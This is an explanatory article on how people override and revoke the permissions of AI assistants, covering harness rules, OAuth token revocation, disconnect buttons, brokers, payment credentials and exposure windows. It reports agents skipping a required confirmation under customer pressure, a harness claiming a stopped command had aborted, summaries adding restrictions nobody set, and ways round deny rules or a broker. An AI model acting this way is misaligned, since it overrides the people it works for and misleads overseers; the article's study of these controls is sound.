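# Human override and revocation of permissions in deployed AI assistants

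## What permissions an assistant holds and what it means to withdraw them

An AI assistant is a language model connected to software that lets it act for a person, such as by reading and sending mail, editing files or paying a bill. To do these things it needs permissions. A permission, in the strict sense, is an authorization to act that some system other than the model checks and enforces. For example, a mailbox refuses any request that comes without a valid credential. Withdrawing a permission is separate from stopping an assistant in the middle of a task, and the two go through different systems, often run by different companies. Pressing Stop can halt the current task but leave all of the assistant's access in place, so that it is working again the next morning.

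Such assistants are ordinary consumer products. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, lets all its users connect it to outside services, on phones as well as computers. Ways to withdraw this access have received less attention. In a NeurIPS workshop paper, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for user permissions and found only six that clearly let a person change or revoke a permission after granting it. The five commercial products they examined did better on this point but still had gaps.

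### The parts of an assistant and the path of one action

A language model by itself only writes text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, sends back the results, and repeats this loop until the work is done. The provider is the company that runs the assistant or its model. Connected services are the outside systems the assistant can act on, such as a mailbox or a bank.

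Imagine a household assistant that can read, send and delete mail, keep the family calendar, and pay with a card that the bank limits to 200 euros a month. Real products can do nearly as much. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists reading, sending and forwarding mail, and creating, changing and deleting calendar events. Suppose someone in the family types "pay the plumber's bill and tell him it's done".

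1. The harness builds a request to the model out of that message, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs: pay, 140 euros, the plumber's account.
3. The harness compares the call with its rules. It can refuse the call, run it, or put an approval request on the family's phone.
4. After a yes, the harness sends the payment request to the bank, together with a credential that shows on whose behalf it comes.
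5. The bank checks the credential and the limit, and pays.
6. The harness hands the result back to the model, which proposes the message to the plumber. That action travels the whole path again, past another rule and to another service with another credential.

Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". Here only the harness, the person who answers the approval request and the bank can refuse the model's request. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the more general point that each trust boundary an action crosses needs its own authorization decision, and that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read the plumber's invoice but not to forward it.

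### Forms of permission and who enforces them

Slides from UT Austin reduce permission design to two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Credentials, operating-system permissions and spending limits mostly determine what the assistant can touch, while rules and approvals in the harness mostly determine when it must ask, though a rule can also forbid a tool outright.

The connected service issues the assistant's credentials. When the family connects its Gmail account, Google shows its own consent screen and, if the family agrees, issues tokens, digital credentials that the assistant presents with its requests. Google enforces the permissions, which are often broader than the family has in mind. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that users may connect fewer Google apps but must approve every permission ChatGPT requests for the apps they choose.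 Google's consent screen for Claude likewise includes permission to send mail from the start. Claude asks before sending because of a rule on Anthropic's side, and in Auto mode an automated check replaces the person's approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

The harness holds and enforces rules and modes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. A mode changes the outcome for many actions at once. Rules and modes can limit how the assistant uses the access a credential grants, but they cannot widen or withdraw that access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission neither disconnects the app nor revokes the access that the person granted at the connected service. If a family moves the setting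 from "Allow all actions" back to "Always ask", the harness changes when it asks for approval, but Google's record of the connection stays the same.

A one-time approval covers a single action, and the harness enforces that limit. The option next to it on the screen may cover far more. If a Claude Code user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command, the program writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same code repository. A standing approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends. To withdraw an approval, a person first has to find out which kind they gave.

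The operating system also enforces permissions. On Android and iOS, an app declares its permissions in advance and the user must grant them before the app can reach certain features or data, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). On a computer, a sandbox can confine the commands that an assistant runs. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the Claude Code process evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox's limits on commands and the programs they launch, whatever they do. The built-in tool for reading files falls outside the sandbox, so only the permission rules restrict it.

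The reliability of a spending limit depends on which system enforces it. The bank's limit applies to each payment with the card, whatever the harness does, but a limit inside the harness works only if the harness counts correctly. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports that version 0.0.3 of the agent library of the same name accepted negative amounts, which could increase an agent's allowance, and ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults. Some caps do not count purchases at all. The budget stop in Joshi's catalogue counts the cost of the model's own requests, so it would not include the price of a sofa that the assistant bought.

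For the household assistant, permissions sit in these places:

| Place | What it holds | Who checks it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar service | A record that the family connected the assistant, and for which actions | The service, at each request |
| Provider's servers | The credentials for mail, calendar and bank | The service that receives them; storage alone checks nothing |
| Assistant's settings | Rules: read freely, ask before sending, deleting or paying | The harness, before each tool call |
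| Current session | One-time approvals, and grants that last until the session ends | The harness, at the matching call |
| Family's phone | The app's access to contacts and files | The phone's operating system, when the app tries to use them |
| Bank | A record of the card's use by the assistant, and the 200-euro limit | The bank, at each payment |
| Conversation | "Don't delete anything from the school" | Nobody |

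A permission setting does not always do what its label says. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set a Claude permission to "Needs approval" and saw Claude create an email draft without asking. The browser's log listed the call as requiring no approval. They could not set any permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without approval, although the same step required it elsewhere in ChatGPT. The finding about Claude may no longer hold, because a later Anthropic help page mentions an "Always ask" setting for some tools.

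### An instruction in the conversation

The sentence about the school's mail is text the model reads, along with the mail itself and everything else in its context. It can change what the model proposes, but no program checks the next tool call against it. In Michael and Roesner's taxonomy, this arrangement falls under the enforcement category "None", which means the agent complies on a best-effort basis. Anthropic likewise says that instructions to Claude Code shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

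Sikaroudi tested how reliably an agent follows an instruction to ask before acting, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays an airline customer and another handles the bookings. The airline's policy requires an explicit yes before any change, and the standard agent receives that policy as text. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back once when the agent asked for confirmation, saying "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." The agent then changed bookings without a yes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1, a model from April 2025. When the customers cooperated, the Haiku agent followed the rule in all 50 tasks.

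A second version of the agent received the tools for changing bookings only when the customer's latest message contained a yes. Its count of unconfirmed changes was zero, but Sikaroudi concedes that this was bound to happen, because the same test for a yes controlled access to the tools and determined whether a change counted as confirmed. The useful evidence comes from the failures of the agent without this restriction, many of which outcome checks missed. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. This is a single-author preprint on one domain with simulated customers, so the exact rates will not carry over to a family's mailbox, but the finding that one impatient sentence can be enough to make an agent skip confirmation probably will.

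Other evidence suggests that models follow instructions more reliably. In a controlled study, *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models a standing policy and a task involving files, calendars, communication or configuration. The models chose correctly in 99.7% of the cases in which the policy required them to ask. This is consistent with Sikaroudi's findings on cooperative customers. A current model will usually do as the family says, but it is unclear what it will do when something in the conversation pushes it to do otherwise.

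Instructions can also change when a conversation is summarized. Once a conversation exceeds the model's context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which the model itself often writes. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that such summaries sometimes added restrictions nobody had set. Vague wording was part of the cause. Replacing the sentence "Some actions need approval." with a more specific one cut the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction from 5.0% to 1.8%, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on fresh test cases. In a test with a planted false approval, appending the true state of the permissions only partly overrode it.

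If someone in the family withdraws permission by writing "you may no longer use my mail", the model may well comply. But the credential remains valid, the rule stays in the settings, and the mail service will accept the next request.

An enforced check tests only what its author wrote it to test. Sikaroudi's gate would treat "yes, but not that one" as consent. A Claude Code rule against a command matches the command's text, and Anthropic cautions that a command that runs the same program in a different form can get past the rule.

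### Revoking, stopping, undoing, overriding, shutting down

Revoking a permission means withdrawing it, so that the system enforcing it refuses later requests. Stopping an assistant means halting its current run, whether or not it keeps its permissions. Undoing an action means restoring what it changed. An override is a human decision that takes precedence over what the assistant is doing or has decided. An everyday example is refusing an approval request. Shutting down a service means taking the assistant, or a system it depends on, out of operation.

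Stopping, overriding and revoking partly overlap. Stopping a run overrides all of it, but many overrides let the run continue. In Claude Code, answering an approval request in the main conversation with a bare "No" ends the turn, while adding a comment to the "No" gives the model the comment as the reason and lets the work continue. Revoking a permission can also leave a run going. When a user adds or removes a rule while Claude is working, the change applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the program delayed the change until the turn finished, so a user who wanted it to apply immediately also had to stop the run.

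A stop can fail to do even what it is defined to do. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the harness that the paper is built on. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command kept running to completion.

Revoking a permission affects only future access. According to OpenAI, disconnecting an account from ChatGPT stops future access through that account but leaves existing conversations, saved files and memories in place. A way to revoke access can also be missing where a user would expect one. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but reopened old sessions still had it. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, only the operating system's controls or removing the app would end the access permanently.

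In the household example, every pair of acts comes apart somewhere:

| Pair | What takes effect | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke and stop | The family disconnects the mailbox during a run, and the mail service refuses the next request | The run carries on and pays the plumber |
| Revoke and undo | The assistant can send no more mail | The message it sent at noon stays in the plumber's inbox |
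| Revoke and override | The family refuses one payment of 140 euros | The permission to pay remains, and the assistant can propose the next bill |
| Revoke and shut down | The provider takes the assistant offline for a day | The credentials stay valid, and the access returns with the service |
| Stop and undo | The family halts a mailbox clean-up after 40 messages | The 40 messages remain in the bin |
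| Stop and override | The family answers "no, pay the smaller invoice first" | The run does not end |
| Stop and shut down | The family stops tonight's run | The service stays up and starts the scheduled run at seven |
| Undo and override | The family restores a deleted calendar entry | The assistant's decision to remove duplicates stands, and it deletes the entry again |
| Undo and shut down | The provider closes the assistant for good | Its mistaken entries remain in the calendar |
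| Override and shut down | The provider switches the assistant off on Thursday | The family's wish to cancel Friday's payment, which the bank has already accepted |

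## How a permission is revoked

Most connected services use OAuth 2.0, a public standard under which an app receives its own credential instead of the user's password. A user can therefore disconnect an assistant from a mailbox on such a service without changing the password. Before OAuth, people commonly gave outside apps their password, and the only way to cut off one app was to change the password, which cut off all of them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists this among the problems that the standard addresses.

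A few connections still use passwords. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the plugins for iCloud mail and calendar use an app-specific password. Apple generates this password for a single app, and the owner can revoke it in the Apple account's settings without changing the main password.

### From consent to the first request

OAuth involves four parties. The resource owner is the family. The client is the assistant, or more exactly the provider's servers, which store its tokens. The resource server holds the mail, and the authorization server issues the tokens once the family has agreed. Google runs both servers for Gmail, but they can be separate systems. Hardt's standard does not define how they communicate, and this omission matters a great deal for revocation.

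1. The family presses Connect, and the assistant sends the browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. The family signs in there and agrees. The password goes only to the authorization server.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code.
4. The provider exchanges the code for an access token and, in most cases, a refresh token.
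5. The assistant presents the access token with each request, and the mailbox checks it before handing over any mail.
6. Once the access token has expired, the mailbox answers with an error. The provider sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which issues a new access token.

The assistant's access now depends on the access token, the refresh token and the grant, which is the authorization server's record of the family's consent. Cancelling the access token alone interrupts access only briefly. The mailbox rejects the next request, but the provider's software handles the rejection as an ordinary expiry and uses the refresh token to get a new access token within moments.

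The family can partly limit the grant in advance. Google sometimes lets a person choose how long an app has access and notifies them before the access ends. The scopes are harder to control, because Claude requests those that a connector lists as required. Anthropic says that if the connector lists none, Claude requests those that the authorization server publishes, which may be broader than the connector needs.

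### The revocation request

Hardt's standard describes how a client obtains tokens. A year later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, added a way for the client to notify the authorization server that it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has uninstalled the app. The provider, not the family, sends this request, and the family usually cannot see whether it has been sent.

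1. The provider sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address over an encrypted connection, with credentials that identify the provider.
2. The server checks the credentials and confirms that it issued the token to this client, so one app cannot cancel another's token.
3. The server invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate all access tokens based on the same grant, provided that it supports this.
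4. The server answers with the code 200, and from then on the provider must not try to use the token.

The proviso in step 3 matters because RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server doesn't support revoking access tokens, an access token that the assistant already holds keeps working after the refresh token is revoked.

In step 4, the server returns 200 even if the token was already invalid, because the token is unusable either way. If the server returns 503 (service unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists, and may try again later. The revocation request has to contain the token, so a provider that deletes its own copy before it receives a 200 can no longer make the request.

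The protocol is intended mainly to remove abandoned tokens and grants that the user has forgotten about. It is not in general meant as a defence against token theft. A resource owner may also revoke a grant independently of the protocol, so clients must be prepared for a token to fail at any time. In practice the family revokes a grant with a button on the mail service's account page, without any help from the assistant's provider.

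Chen and Su (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, argue that RFC 7009 is too coarse for AI agents. A request covers one token, gives no reason and cannot suspend access temporarily or withdraw only part of it. The family therefore cannot use it to stop the assistant from sending mail while still letting it read mail. There is also no standard way to notify the resource server. Chen and Su propose a request that identifies the agent instead of a token and can remove individual scopes or suspend the agent for a number of seconds. The response gives the number of tokens revoked and lists any failures. The proposal is an early individual draft by two China Mobile employees. Its security section is still empty and it expires on 29 October 2026, so mail services are unlikely to support it yet.

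### What the disconnect buttons do

The family can revoke the permission by pressing a button in the assistant or one at the mail service. The two actions look the same to them.

According to Anthropic's *General questions*, pressing Disconnect removes Claude's access immediately. Anthropic says elsewhere that it deletes the tokens from its systems, and that users can also revoke Claude's access in the outside service's own settings. Deleting the tokens is enough to stop Claude, which needs them to access the mailbox. But unless Anthropic also sends Google a revocation request, the grant remains valid at Google, and a stolen copy of the refresh token would still work.

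Other providers describe the effect of disconnecting in similarly general terms. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* explains that disconnecting withdraws Mistral's authorization, after which requests from its assistant, le Chat, fail. OpenAI is no more specific about its disconnect button, but adds that the connected service may have separate controls for unlinking.

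Companies whose services connect to Claude give more direct instructions. Kive's *Manage and troubleshoot* tells users that they can manage the connection from Claude's settings, but that revoking it at Kive is "the authoritative disconnect." PriceLabs' *Disconnect from Claude* asks users to disconnect on both sides to remove the connection fully. Withdrawing only some permissions can be clumsy. To change read or write permissions, a PriceLabs user must first disconnect at PriceLabs and then reconnect with a different selection.

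Kive has a point on the technical side. The service's button makes the service itself stop accepting the assistant's access, even if the provider's server is down or the provider ignores the request. The assistant's button relies on the provider to honor the request, but it is more convenient because the family can find every connected service in one list.

The family can roughly check whether the assistant's disconnect button revoked the grant by looking at the list of authorizations that a service can show its user. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that invalidated grants no longer appear in that list. If the family disconnects Gmail in the assistant and Google still lists the assistant as having access to the account, the grant is probably still valid.

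Google's own page lists three kinds of link for the same app. One gives the app access to the person's Google account, another lets the person sign in to the app with Google, and the third gives Google access to the person's account at the app. The assistant loses access to the mailbox only when the person removes the first kind.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
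| ChatGPT: Disconnect, in the settings for apps or plugins | Stops future access through that account; for Gmail, OpenAI also stops the related monitoring of the mailbox | Other accounts connected to the same app, and connections that a workspace administrator manages |
| ChatGPT: pause a task that new mail triggers | Stops that task from processing new mail | The Gmail connection |
| Claude: the switch under "Connectors" in a chat | Turns the connector on or off, according to Anthropic | The connection to the Google account |
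| Claude: Disconnect, in the settings for connectors | Deletes the tokens from Anthropic's systems | Possibly the grant at Google |
| Gemini: disconnect an app under "Connected Apps" | Stops Gemini from using the app again | Information in past chats, which Gemini might still use, as Google warns |
| Google account: "Remove access" | Ends the app's access to the account, according to Google | Data that the app has already copied |
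| Google account: "Stop using Sign in with Google" | Ends automatic sign-in to the app | The app's separate access to the account |
| Google account: "Delete link", under "Linked account" | Ends Google's access to the person's account at the app | The app's separate access to the Google account |

If a family uses an assistant through an employer or a school, disconnecting an app may stop less than they expect. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, workspace-managed synchronization can continue for other authorized users after one person disconnects.

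Business software often lets an administrator revoke either one person's connection or the client, which is the app's registration for everyone. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes both options for Agent Builder, a product that lets outside assistants use a company's tools. A user whose connection is revoked can go through the consent steps again, but if the administrator revokes the client, all its users lose access and cannot reconnect through it. Removing an employee from the company's sign-in system revokes neither, so an administrator has to revoke that person's connections by hand.

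### How the refusal reaches the mailbox

Suppose the family removes the assistant's access to Gmail through Google at 8 p.m., and the assistant's software requests new mail a minute later. Whether Gmail rejects the request depends on how it checks tokens. The four designs below are general, and Gmail stands for any mail service.

#### Looking up the token

The access token can be just a reference to a record held by the authorization server. The mailbox then has to query that server to find out what the token stands for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this exchange. The mailbox identifies itself and sends the token. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this mailbox may accept it, then replies that the token is active or inactive. The reply can include an active token's scopes, client and expiry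 time, but it should not say why a token is inactive.

At a minute past eight, the authorization server returns "not active", and the mailbox refuses access. Only the authorization server's record has to change, and in the household example the family changed it by pressing the button. But the mailbox relies entirely on the server's response, so if the server doesn't check for revocation, the mailbox will accept a revoked token and cannot detect the error.

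Caching also weakens the design. Checking the token on every request takes time and adds traffic, so Richer allows the mailbox to store an answer and reuse it. If the mailbox stored "active" at two minutes to eight, it may keep accepting the revoked token until that answer expires. The mailbox must not keep an answer past the token's expiry time, and a service with sensitive data can turn caching off. Elastic similarly says that when an administrator revokes a client, its existing tokens stop working "at the next validation."

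#### Trusting a signed token

A self-contained token contains the authorization data and a signature, so the mailbox can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting another system. If the permission is revoked before the token expires, the mailbox still provides access to the mail because it doesn't check the authorization server, where the revocation is recorded.

The assistant's access ends when its access token expires. The provider's software then sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which refuses to issue another access token. The lifetime of the access token therefore limits how long a revoked assistant can keep reading, so designers choose short lifetimes. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice of design to each service's risk analysis, since quick revocation requires more storage and communication.

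"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (RFC 7009, 2013) suggests an extra exchange between the authorization server and the resource server for services that want both signed tokens and immediate revocation. No standard for that exchange existed at the time.

#### Pushing the news to each service

The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has since developed the Shared Signals Framework for such exchanges. A sender (here the authorization server) transmits signed messages about security events to subscribed receivers (here the mailbox). Each message identifies the event type and the person, session or device concerned. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines event types such as "session revoked".

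In the household example, the authorization server sends the message just after eight. The mailbox verifies the signature, acknowledges receipt and records that the assistant's session has ended. A minute later it refuses the request, even though the token's signature is valid and the token has not expired.

When a revocation is pushed as an event, every service that accepts the token has to receive the message and act on it. A calendar service that never subscribed, or that could not receive messages at the time, keeps accepting the assistant's token until it expires. An acknowledgement confirms only that the message arrived, and the receiving service decides what to do with it. Pushed events are therefore best treated as an addition to short token lifetimes, which still limit the damage when a message goes missing.

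#### Keeping the token away from the assistant

In the broker design, a separate program called the broker holds the credential for the mailbox, and the assistant has no credential of its own. When the assistant requests new mail, the broker checks the family's current rules and, if they allow it, adds the credential and passes the request on. To revoke the permission, the family changes the rule at the broker, which then refuses the request at a minute past eight. The change doesn't have to be sent to the assistant or the mailbox.

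Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems built on this separation. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. SUDP is stricter, because the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. Approval to send the plumber one message would not let the assistant send a second, so there is less standing permission to revoke.

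Zhou and Zhang state that both systems require every use of the credential to go through the intermediary. This condition is easy to violate at home. If the assistant can also control a browser in which the family is logged in to its mail, it can still reach the mail after the broker refuses a request. The broker is also a single point of failure. If it does not process the family's revocation order, requests keep reaching the mailbox with a valid credential and look normal.

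Consumer assistants already have a partial broker, since the provider keeps the access tokens on its own servers, where the model can't reach them. This protects a family if the model misbehaves. A family that no longer trusts the provider needs to use the mail service's button to revoke access, because the provider controls the broker.

### Revocable forwarding

The broker is an old idea from research on capabilities in operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also gives its holder the right to use that object. A program with a capability for a file can open the file without the system checking a list of permitted users. For decades, critics objected that capabilities were impossible to revoke, because a program can keep them, copy them and pass them on, and the original owner has no list of users from which to remove it.

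In his 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, David Redell made capabilities revocable by adding a level of indirection. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), by Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, presents his solution and describes irrevocability as one of three misconceptions about capabilities. In the paper's example, Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol and be able to withdraw it later.

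1. Alice creates a forwarder, a small object that passes every message it receives on to Carol, and a revoker that can switch the forwarder off.
2. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder and keeps the revoker. Bob gets no capability for Carol herself.
3. Bob sends his messages to the forwarder, and they reach Carol.
4. Alice uses the revoker. Bob still holds a perfectly good capability for the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes anything on.

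The family corresponds to Alice, the assistant to Bob, the mailbox to Carol and the broker to the forwarder. The forwarder has two properties that a shared password lacks. First, nobody needs to find and destroy Bob's copies, which answers the objection. Every copy goes through the same forwarder and stops working when it is switched off. This includes any access the assistant has handed to sub-agents. Second, Alice can create a separate forwarder for each recipient, so cutting off Bob does not affect anyone else.

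The construction also has a gap. If Carol's reply to Bob contains a direct reference to another object, Bob can still use that object after Alice switches off the forwarder. A modern equivalent is an email with a link that opens a shared folder without a sign-in. An assistant that read the link through the broker could still open the folder after the family closed the broker's path to the mailbox. To close the gap, the forwarder would have to wrap every such reference in another forwarder, which is possible inside one operating system but much harder across the web.

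### Payment credentials for shopping agents

Relying on someone to notice a problem and revoke a payment permission in time is risky, so designers try to issue credentials that can do little harm. The narrowest arrangement gives the assistant no standing right to spend. OpenAI describes this arrangement for plugins that support transactions such as asset trades. Connecting the account authorizes no transaction, and a saved app permission does not give standing permission to trade. The user confirms each transaction separately in a flow that the financial provider controls, and can withhold authority by declining. Disconnecting the account still matters because the connection exposes data. These actions are currently available only to adults with a ChatGPT account registered in the United States.

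For shopping, the credential has to reach the merchant, because the merchant has to charge the card. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a method for this called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. In its first version, the buyer confirms a purchase in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT sends the payment details to a payment company along with an allowance. The allowance specifies a maximum amount and currency, one merchant, one checkout and an expiry time. The payment company returns a token, which ChatGPT passes to the merchant.

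If the household assistant bought a 90-euro tap this way, the shop could charge the token only once, for that checkout, for up to 90 euros and before the token expired. A thief who copied the token could not spend it at another shop. In Stripe's implementation, the company that operates the shopping agent can also revoke an unused token before it expires. The buyer cannot revoke the token directly and depends on that company to offer a cancel button and to act when the buyer presses it.

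Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, covers purchases that an agent makes while the person is away. In the first version, the person signs an intent mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The mandate has an expiry time and can restrict the purchase to certain merchants or products. Like a signed access token, it still looks valid after the person changes their mind. A merchant that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept it, so cancelling it early requires a record of withdrawn mandates that someone in the payment chain checks.

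The family can stop payments more dependably through the bank. Card networks can replace a card's number with a token for one device, merchant or agent, and the bank can suspend that token while the card keeps working. Mastercard announced such tokens for AI agents, called Agent Pay, in April 2025. If the household assistant pays with one, the family can have the bank suspend the token, and the bank will decline new charges even if the assistant, its provider or the shop still has the payment details on file.

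## Whether revocation can be immediate

Companies and standards often call revocation immediate. Anthropic uses the word for Claude's Disconnect button, and Lodderstedt and colleagues use it for tokens in the OAuth revocation standard. But directly after stating that invalidation "takes place immediately", they add that in practice it may have reached some servers but not others, and they ask implementers to keep that period short. Guaranteeing no delay at all requires a tradeoff.

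### What "immediate" can mean

Suppose again that the family removes the assistant's access to its mailbox at 8 p.m. "Immediate" could refer to any of these events:

- The authorization server has recorded the revocation.
- No enforcement point still accepts the permission. An enforcement point is a place where a system checks a request and allows or refuses it, here each of the mail service's servers.
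- No further effect occurs, because everything the assistant started under the permission has either finished or come to nothing.

A success message on the family's screen may mean only that the authorization server has recorded the revocation. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, a transmitter queues a signed message about it, a receiver acknowledges the message, the receiver stores it, every gateway that checks the agent's tool calls starts refusing them, and no guarded effect occurs during a fixed observation period. They call a revocation complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway enforces it, and no guarded effect occurs during the observation period. In their experiments, some gateways kept accepting calls after the receiver had stored the message.

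Refusing new requests does not prevent further effects either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a binding commitment. Similarly, an assistant might ask a mail service at 7:59 to empty a folder. If the service queues the job and runs it at 8:02 without rechecking the token, the mail is deleted even though the service has refused every new request since 8:00.

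People who press a Disconnect button probably expect that nothing more will happen. That is the strictest of the three meanings, and the mail service can't meet that expectation until it has at least stopped accepting requests.

### The impossibility argument

Recording a revocation on one machine is quick. The argument that enforcement can't be guaranteed to follow at once rests on four premises.

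1. The machine that records the revocation and the machine that checks the assistant's request are separate.
2. A message from one to the other takes time, and the network can lose it.
3. A machine can act only on information that has reached it.
4. When a request arrives, the machine has to accept or refuse it. Keeping the assistant waiting until the connection returns amounts to refusing it for that long.

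A mail service can't guarantee both immediate revocation and uninterrupted access if the connection between the authorization server and the mailbox can fail. Suppose the connection fails at 7:59 p.m., a family revokes its assistant's permission to delete mail at 8:00, and the assistant asks the mailbox to delete a message at 8:01. The mailbox can't distinguish this request from one made under a valid permission during the same outage, so it has to treat both the same way. If it accepts, the assistant deletes mail under a revoked permission. If it refuses requests whose permissions it can't confirm, it also blocks every other family's assistant, even when the permission is valid.

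This is a special case of the CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance), which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Gilbert and Lynch proved in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). They define the terms strictly. Consistency means that a read that begins after a write has finished returns the written value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that the system keeps these properties even when the network loses any number of messages.

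In their proof, Gilbert and Lynch divide the machines into two groups and suppose that the network loses every message between them. One group completes a write. The other group later receives a read request and, because it has received no information about the write, returns the old value, which violates consistency. In the household example, the write is the family's revocation and the read is the mailbox's check.

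Complete network splits are rare, but without clocks the conflict between consistency and availability remains even when every message arrives, because a machine can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one. If machines have clocks and every message either arrives within a known time or never arrives, a machine can detect a network failure by waiting long enough. It can then give correct answers whenever the network works and risk outdated ones only when it doesn't. But Gilbert and Lynch also prove that, even with clocks, a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a split.

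A service could instead delay the confirmation, with the authorization server showing the family "access removed" only after every enforcement point had acknowledged the order. The family would never see a false confirmation, but during a split it would see none at all. This can work well for edits to a shared document, where a delay does little harm, but it works less well for a revocation, because the assistant can go on deleting mail while the family waits. The family at least knows that the revocation isn't reliable yet and can try something else, such as stopping the run.

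### A single central check

The argument assumes separate machines, but an engineer could try to have one machine both record revocations and check every request. No revocation would then need to be sent to another machine. A broker comes close to this arrangement, as does a mailbox that uses the live token lookup standardized by Richer and never stores the results.

Gilbert and Lynch discuss this design too. One designated machine holds the current value, and every other machine forwards requests to it and waits for the reply. The answers are always up to date, but a request goes unanswered if the network loses a message it depends on. The central check therefore fits the theorem, because it gives up availability in exchange for consistency.

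If the central machine fails, every assistant that relies on it stops working, even if its user wants it to continue. Even when the machine works, each action has to wait for its reply. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, reports that Microsoft rejected live lookups for Entra ID, the service that organizations use to sign people in to Microsoft products. Microsoft considers an additional round trip for every request too much overhead at its scale.

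A large service has to run its central check on many servers, each with a copy of the record. A revocation has to reach every copy, and until it does, some servers can give outdated answers. Requiring a majority of servers to agree prevents this, but then the service can't respond when too many of them are unreachable.

Even a single perfect machine would leave some actions in flight, meaning accepted before the revocation but not yet finished. If the user revokes permission at eight and the machine approved a deletion a tenth of a second earlier, the mailbox may carry it out just after eight. That matters little for one message but a great deal for a queued job that empties a folder. Zhu and Wang conclude that every service involved needs its own barrier at the commit point, the moment after which the assistant's side can no longer withdraw an action by itself. Each service also has to account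 for the actions it accepted before its barrier was in place, some of which may have arrived after the user's order.

### The exposure window

The exposure window, W, is the time between the order to revoke and the last moment at which an action under the old permission can still take effect. It depends on three quantities, all measured in seconds:

- L is the remaining life of the access token when the family gives the order.
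- D is the delay until the enforcement point receives the revocation.
- f is the time that an action already accepted needs to finish.

The enforcement point stops accepting the token when the token expires or when the revocation arrives, whichever comes first. The last request it accepts comes just before that moment, and its effect follows up to f seconds later. In the worst case, therefore:

$$W = \min(L, D) + f$$

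During a network split, D has no upper limit, so L determines how long revocation can take. Retries don't change this. Gilbert and Lynch describe a central machine that resends each change until every other machine has acknowledged it. This limits how long outdated answers can persist after the connection returns, but not how long the split lasts.

The formula assumes that the authorization server issues no new access token after the revocation order. If the refresh token still works, the assistant can replace each access token as it expires, so L has no limit. If the mailbox looks tokens up and stores the answers, L is the time until the stored answer expires. For an assistant connected to several services, the family has to calculate W for each and take the longest. Some credentials, including many API keys, never expire, so their window depends only on D and has no limit during a split.

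Suppose the household assistant misunderstands a request to tidy the school's mail and starts deleting five messages a second. For simplicity, let f be zero. If the mailbox accepts signed tokens that last an hour and isn't notified of revocations, an assistant that obtained its token just before the family pressed the button can go on to delete 18,000 messages.

A shorter window means more frequent checks. The last column below assumes a service with a million active sessions that rechecks each one once per window.

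| Exposure window | Messages deleted at five a second | Checks per second for a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18,000 | about 280 |
| 35 seconds | 175 | about 28,600 |
| 1 second | 5 | 1,000,000 |

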